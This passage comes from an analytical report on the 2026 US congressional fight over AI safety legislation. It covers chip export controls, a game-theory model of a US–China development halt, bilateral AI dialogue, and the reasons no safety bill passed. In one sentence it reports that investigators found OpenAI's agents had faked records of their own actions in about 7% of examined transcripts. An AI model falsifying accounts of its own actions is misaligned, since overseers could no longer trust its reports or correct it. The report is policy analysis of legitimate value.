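Members who want to win the race and members who want a pause both have a reason to limit the chips China can buy. Export controls could lengthen the American lead without slowing American developers, and a longer lead would allow a longer pause. Casar wants both export controls and domestic rules because he thinks together they would slow dangerous development around the world.

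By 4 December Congress was close to passing such controls. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate banking committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

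| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported advanced AI chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| MATCH Act | Further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by Dutch and Japanese companies |

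The final text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the package was likely to pass. It was unclear how long the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would ban selling China the most advanced chips. Lau and colleagues had described the ban on 1 December as permanent, whereas Eastland reported a minimum of 18 months. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act so that it would require equipment makers to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than forbid them to do so.

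Many members who worry about China support these controls. Speaker Mike Johnson, who warned against smothering American innovation with AI rules, favours adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, as does House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Elizabeth Warren backs all three bills. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve a milder version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences (Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

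It is harder to tell whether the best-known objectors to a halt are consistent, because neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention where Cruz, Ernst, Guthrie or Lieu stand on the three bills. The four members' votes on the defence package will not settle the question. The package also sets military policy and raises service members' pay, so a member could vote for it while disliking the chip provisions.

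The government has been inconsistent about restricting China's access to computing power. In 2025 the White House backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove an earlier chip measure by Banks from the defence bill. That December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, one generation older than the Blackwells, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. That is about one and a half times the 572,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in China in the first half of the year, though chips differ greatly in power. None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, and Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. In November the department also restricted Chinese companies' rental of computing power from foreign data centres.

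Opposing chip controls isn't necessarily hypocritical. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to restrict exports of satellite technology. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and he fears that chip controls will similarly help Huawei. He thinks the United States will win by getting other countries to build on its technology. His argument is a good reason to care about sales to neutral countries, but it is less persuasive for the chips that Chinese companies need to train frontier models, because Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington sells. His figures show Huawei's shipments rising from just over 300,000 in the same period a year earlier, but they don't show how much of that growth the controls caused.

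Controls might also make an agreement harder to reach. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, which they cannot do if the chips are already in China.

### A worked example with two countries

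A simple example with invented numbers shows which kind of halt the objection works against. Suppose the United States and China can each either build superintelligence or stop. For the United States, controlling the first superintelligence scores 40 points, living under a Chinese lead scores −60, and a world with no superintelligence scores 0. Loss of control scores −200, whichever country causes it.

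A country that builds alone has a 10% chance of losing control. If both countries build, they hurry, which raises the overall chance to 20%. Each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the average result for the United States.

| | China builds | China stops |
|---|---|---|
| **US builds** | −48 | +16 |
| **US stops** | −74 | 0 |

If both countries build, the United States has a 20% chance of losing 200 points, which contributes −40 to its expected score. In the other 80% of cases, it is equally likely to gain 40 or lose 60, an average of −10, which contributes −8. The total is −48. If only China builds, the United States has a 90% chance of losing 60 and a 10% chance of losing 200, for a total of −74. If only the United States builds, it has a 90% chance of gaining 40 and a 10% chance of losing 200, for a total of +16.

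On these numbers Ernst is right. If China builds, the United States does better by building too, because it ends up at −48 rather than −74. It also does better by building if China stops. China faces the same choice, so both countries build and end up at −48, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The objection is a good argument against a halt by the United States alone, but not against a joint halt, provided that each country can check what the other is doing. Cruz has called AI a "binary choice" between America winning and China winning (in another PolitiQuote transcript), which leaves out the possibility that both stop.

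Changing the assumptions can make even a unilateral halt the better choice. If a country loses 1,000 points for losing control instead of 200, racing scores −208 and stopping alone scores −154. With the other numbers unchanged, stopping alone scores higher once the penalty exceeds 460. People who think AI could kill everyone would set the penalty far above that. The calculation gives a precise form to the reply that a country which loses control has won nothing, because it shows how bad the disaster must be for avoiding it to matter more than coming first.

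But the reply also works only if an American halt reduces the total risk. In the example, stopping cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. If China building alone were just as dangerous as both countries racing, the United States would gain no safety by stopping and would do better to build, however terrible the disaster. Castro makes roughly this assumption when he says the ban would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". Casar assumes the opposite, because he thinks American restraint would slow Chinese developers too. Their disagreement is partly factual, and better evidence on how much Chinese companies depend on American models would help settle it.

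The better choice also depends on how China responds. Suppose an American halt might persuade China to stop, while continued American work would certainly keep China building. With the original numbers, racing then gives the United States −48, while stopping gives it −74 if China carries on and 0 if China stops too. Stopping is better if the chance that China carries on is below about 65%. The same limit applies to the chance that China cheats on a treaty, so an agreement that China might secretly break could still be worth signing. If a Chinese lead counts as a loss of 200 points instead of 60, as Cruz might insist, the limit falls to 52%.

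Someone who thinks that the United States would probably win and that the danger is small could still reject a joint halt. With a 90% chance of coming first and a 5% chance of losing control, racing scores +18.5, compared with 0 if both sides stop. President Trump's position is close to this: he calls the danger a hoax and says the American lead is large. Cruz thinks the lead is small and finds the warnings frightening, so on his view of the facts, a joint halt that both sides could verify ought to be attractive.

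### Could the two countries check a joint halt?

Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on a ban at their September summit, modeled on Reagan's nuclear agreement with Gorbachev (Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026)). Casar compared the competition to a race in which whoever crosses the finish line falls off "a steep, deadly cliff".

The nuclear precedent shows that rivals can agree when both fear the same disaster, but an AI treaty would be harder to verify. Inspectors in the 1980s could count missiles and watch launchers being destroyed. An AI model is a set of files that can be copied, and an inspector outside a running data centre can't tell whether it is training a superintelligence or recommending videos. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check than a ban on a level of intelligence, because the chips and electricity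 are difficult to hide, but it would have the same weakness as any compute threshold.

The Chip Security Act could make a pause slightly easier to enforce, because tracking would give the American government a better idea of where exported chips are. But it would not cover chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. Inspectors would need access to the data centres that use those chips, and China would presumably ask for the same access to American ones. American companies would then have to let foreign inspectors near their most valuable secrets. Guthrie is right that a global pause would be hard to enforce, but Washington could still have reason to try, because an imperfect agreement can be better than a race.

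Casar does not want to wait for a treaty. He argues that "putting up guardrails now" would show that the United States is serious about a deal. This might work, but it would weaken the American bargaining position, because China would already have much of what it wanted from an agreement. One solution would be a pause that expired after a fixed period unless China accepted inspections. That would show good faith and limit the loss if China refused, and it would do both better than an open-ended pause.

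In Roll Call, Ro Khanna asked only for an agreement on inspections and safety standards, not a ban. Inspectors could learn how advanced the other side's AI was and practise the methods a later halt would need. Such an agreement would also require less of Beijing than a ban, which makes it a more realistic place to start.

### The US–China dialogue

On 9 September 2026 Senator Chris Van Hollen called for an urgent dialogue with China on safety rules and testing (Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). Two weeks later, on the eve of the summit, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement with standards for developing and testing frontier models, human control over autonomous systems, and "technological verification of any agreed upon terms" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails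 With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause (IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026).

The summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a plan for a hotline the two governments would use to tell each other about incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the Chinese government's version of the announcement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Neither version commits anyone to limit what they build.

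Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. By 10 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", but he gave no details or date (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

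The senators had therefore got part of what they asked for: high-level talks, a promise to compare testing methods and a statement on military AI. The governments had announced no binding standards, means of verification or mutual pause. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire thought even September's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Still, the talks undermine the claim that China will not discuss restraint at all. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

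Congress could make the incident channel more useful without waiting for Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. The FRONTIER Act's incident reporting could serve as the American system, but most reports would be confidential, so Congress would also have to decide what officials could tell China and how quickly.

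## Why had no bill passed by December 2026?

Republican leaders decided which bills reached the floor in 2026, and most of them saw no need for a vote on limiting AI. Supporters of legislation also disagreed about what to pass, so no proposal had broad backing. Democrats will control the schedule from January, but they have not agreed on a bill either.

### The attempt to act in September

On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, senators from both parties seemed close to introducing an AI safety bill, possibly as early as the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). About a day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go, though their bill was still the most likely to advance that year.

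The first argument in the House was about the calendar. Members were due back on 14 September for one week, then would leave until 9 November. Anna Paulina Luna had asked for a special session. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards", as Solender (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*. Fellow Democrats Ted Lieu, Lori Trahan and George Whitesides also signed it. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that the Democrats conceded that reasonable people could differ over how to regulate the technology, but not over the need to act.

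Both Republican leaders left some room for legislation. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, though he wanted a "light touch". He had spoken to Amy Klobuchar about their draft on the Saturday night (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*, 2026). Johnson said "we may need to do something" but stressed corporate responsibility. By 15 September he sounded firmer, saying of the companies, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." He also ruled out a moratorium, saying the country would lose its edge over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

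The same day, seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the group, and the Republicans were Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The ten members called the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta "warning shots", and asked the House to take up legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that they also cited investigators' finding that OpenAI's agents had faked records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined.

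None of the bills promoted in the lawmakers' letter to House leaders would have stopped anyone from building superintelligence. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* names four: the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms, and bills on research, risk management and AI's environmental impact. The letter is good evidence that some Republicans wanted a vote on AI legislation, but it is no evidence that they wanted to slow AI development.

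FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early. Obernolte, who had signed the letter, doubted that extra weeks in September would have produced a law. He was probably right, since no safety bill was ready for a final vote. But the House could have used the time to hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act, which would have made an autumn vote more likely.

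The Senate stayed for two more weeks. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had raised extinction in 2023, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. Unanimous consent is the Senate's fastest way to pass a bill, but a single objection blocks it. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably afterwards, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). His kill switch bill did not become law either.

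By 29 September the talks between Thune, Ted Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold he was frustrated that, without bipartisan agreement, his committee could not mark up the bill until the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress.

### Control of the floor

Republican leaders could move quickly when they wanted to. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require states to consider making data centre owners pay the extra electricity costs they cause. Senate leaders then brought the bill to the floor without a Senate hearing, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). It failed there because Democrats considered it too weak to be worth passing; Chuck Schumer complained that it was "optional."

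The safety bills did not get the same treatment. Eleven bills containing most of the package that Obernolte and Trahan had drafted in June cleared the House science committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most of these dealt with less contentious matters, such as research and training, so controversy alone doesn't explain the delay. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, cited the short timetable and other priorities. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's warning, had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

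House members could not have bypassed Johnson that month. A discharge petition can force a bill out of committee only after 30 legislative days there. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July, and the House had been in recess for most of the time since.

Johnson justified not acting by telling CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He is right that few members understand the technology, and he says he has never used a chatbot. But Congress doesn't understand aircraft engines either, and it leaves the technical rules to an agency that does. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would similarly leave testing to specialists. Johnson also claimed that companies can slow down by themselves, but this argument is weaker because they are competing with one another.

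### Trump's opposition

President Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The government does have some of this power, as the Commerce Department's June directive against Anthropic showed. But that power was improvised, and a president who considers the danger a hoax is unlikely to use it often.

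Reuters took Trump's comments to mean that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, which would make the Senate draft unlikely to become law even if Congress passed it. Thune disagreed. On 23 September he said that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, as *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported. Six days later Trump signed the White House accord on internal controls and audits. This gave Thune reason to think that Trump accepted the case for audits, though compliance was voluntary and Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

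No bill reached Trump for him to sign or veto. If his opposition mattered, it was by making Republicans less willing to take a political risk for a bill he might block. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, still rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to regulate itself first and Congress to write some of the results into law later. Cruz and Thune kept negotiating after Trump's post, and Cruz blamed the stalemate on the lack of a deal with Democrats. He had an interest in blaming the other party, but the two parties did disagree, especially over state laws.

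### The dispute over preemption

Developers would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and many Republicans want federal law to replace state laws on frontier AI. Many Democrats fear that Congress would replace working state laws with a weaker federal one. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state laws did not show whether senators would accept preemption in exchange for a federal standard.

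The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed that exchange. It would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would override one California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another, which covers labelling AI-generated content. Federal rules would also have replaced frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act of July narrowed the clause overriding state laws, but some Democrats and safety advocates still disliked it.

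The Senate negotiators had the same problem. Reuters reported that one part of their draft would have let companies go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block a model, and would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed both a light-touch approach and preemption by a weak federal standard. She had commented on the draft but was outside the talks in mid-September. A deal that left her out might have divided the Democrats whose votes it needed.

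Preemption is therefore a serious obstacle, because a bill loses Democratic votes if it includes preemption and Republican votes if it doesn't. Congress may still be able to overcome this. Trahan's revised bill and Marsha Blackburn's draft would both let states go further, and Josh Hawley also wants states to be free to act. A federal minimum might lose Obernolte and Cruz but keep some of the Republicans who most distrust the companies.

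### Too many committees

Obernolte and Trahan split their 269-page draft into separate bills so that each House committee would get its own part. The draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programmes as well as safety, and as many as eight committees could have claimed a share of it if it had been introduced as one bill. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said on 17 September. He hoped that the energy and commerce committee would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that the House could vote on a recombined package in December. By November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

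Overlapping jurisdictions slowed the package but were not the main reason it stalled. The science committee approved its bills within two months of the draft's release, after which they waited for Johnson to act. S. 2938 went to only one Senate committee and made no more progress than the package.

### Disagreement about the remedy

The bills' supporters disagreed about which agency should be in charge. S. 2938 would give the job to the Department of Energy, the FRONTIER Act to Commerce, the AI Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security, the American AI Security Act to the National Security Agency, and the Sanders–Casar bill to a proposed new department. The choice would affect how much the public learns. Trahan said at a Washington event in September that she wanted the work done in Commerce, "where the public can see it, rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Josh Gottheimer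 prefers the security agencies because their staff have clearances.

Congress could combine most of the narrower bills if their sponsors resolved such conflicts, since testing, incident reports and a shutdown power can coexist. A ban is harder to add because audits are designed for continued development, and a member who supports audits to make American AI more trustworthy may not want to end the race.

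Supporters of prohibitions have not agreed on a single text. Ro Khanna co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill but also plans his own Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, that act would instead outlaw models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress or an agency had put safeguards in place. It would also punish employees who disable safeguards or deploy unauthorised systems. Abdul El-Sayed's framework would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement.

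In September this disagreement mattered less than Johnson's control of the House floor, because he would have been unlikely to schedule a strict bill however many Democrats supported it. The disagreement will matter more when Democrats set the schedule. On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption or on which core ideas could go into a final law.

### What the election changed

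Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The other three House seats were not yet in either party's total.

AI was an issue in the campaign, but voters did not clearly ask for a ban. Crowell & Moring report that in one exit poll, 56% of respondents said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, people angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as people afraid of extinction.

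The day after the midterm elections, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She sits on the House oversight subcommittee for cybersecurity and information technology but leads no committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, so she can influence the agenda but not set it.

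A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is more cautious. Whitesides, Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran lead it, and more than two dozen House members have joined. The caucus wants to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership in it. It plans to respond to a serious malfunction or attack by using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. That could have helped in July, when the public knew only what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose. But a caucus is a voluntary group that cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas, so it would depend on companies to cooperate.

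Democrats are also arguing about whether to create a committee for AI. Solender reported that Lieu privately proposed a bipartisan select committee to party leaders before the election. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, did not rule one out in October, but some incoming chairs have since lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee in letters to the two candidates for Democratic leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said. Van Hollen wanted a joint committee, with members from both chambers. Ron Wyden of Oregon asked for details, and Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Schumer defeated Van Hollen on 1 December and has not said what he thinks of the idea.

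A new committee would solve the problem of eight committees sharing one bill only if Congress let it write and approve legislation, which is the power the existing chairs have the most reason to resist giving it. Without that power, the committee could investigate and hold hearings, but its recommendations would still go to the same chairs.

In the first week of December, Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be treated as a national emergency. He said "it is insane to continue building" a technology that many experts say people cannot control. He expects to chair the committee on health, education, labour and pensions, where he could hold public hearings instead of private briefings like the one he arranged in September. He has not endorsed a separate AI committee, and said Democrats must prioritise the issue however they organise the work.

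By 4 December the lame-duck session had produced no AI safety law. In September Cruz had talked of holding a markup during the session, but by November he was hoping for agreement on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress". The AI measures that did advance concerned chip exports and electricity. Negotiators had agreed to put the chip export measures in the defence bill. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that would also protect consumers from data centre costs, but the energy bill still faced amendments and a final vote.

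### How many Republicans would a bill need?

If every Democrat supported a bill and every member voted, it would need the following numbers on the seat count of 1 December.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

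If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. A Senate majority could vote to weaken the 60-vote rule, as earlier majorities did for nominations. Democrats would then no longer need four Senate Republicans to end debate, but they would still need 11 to override a veto.

Democrats might not unite behind a ban. Gary Peters worries about the US holding back if China does not, and Hickenlooper's priorities are third-party evaluation, national security and clear rules for companies. Schumer's spokeswoman promised a law that would keep "America at the forefront of innovation". The ban's supporters would need a Republican vote to replace each Democrat who voted no. If ten Democratic senators opposed a ban, supporters would need 14 Republicans for cloture and 21 to override a veto. If 50 House Democrats opposed it, supporters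 would need nine House Republicans to pass it and 81 to override a veto. No Republican had publicly backed the ban in September.

Bills about electricity costs have come closest to these numbers. The 73 senators who voted to take up the energy bill would be enough for cloture and an override, although a vote to begin debate is easier to cast than a vote against a president. Chip controls also have wide support in both parties, but neither kind of bill limits what American companies can build.

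Among the bills that would regulate frontier models, those on testing, audits and incident reports are closest to 60 votes in the Senate. If every Democrat agreed, four Republicans would be needed. Hawley and Blackburn, who already sponsor S. 2938, would be two of them if both are still in the Senate. Thune and Cruz would make four, but they have been working on a different bill, and a version mild enough for them might lose Cantwell and other Democrats. Overriding a veto looks much less likely. That would take 31 Republicans in the House, and even if all but one of the FRONTIER Act's 11 co-sponsors were Republicans, adding Obernolte would bring the total to only 11.

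A bill that Trump would sign would be much easier to pass, because it would need only the four Republican senators. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. If Thune is right about the president, Democrats might get testing or incident reporting into such a package, but hardly a ban on superintelligence, since Trump wants to encourage the technology.
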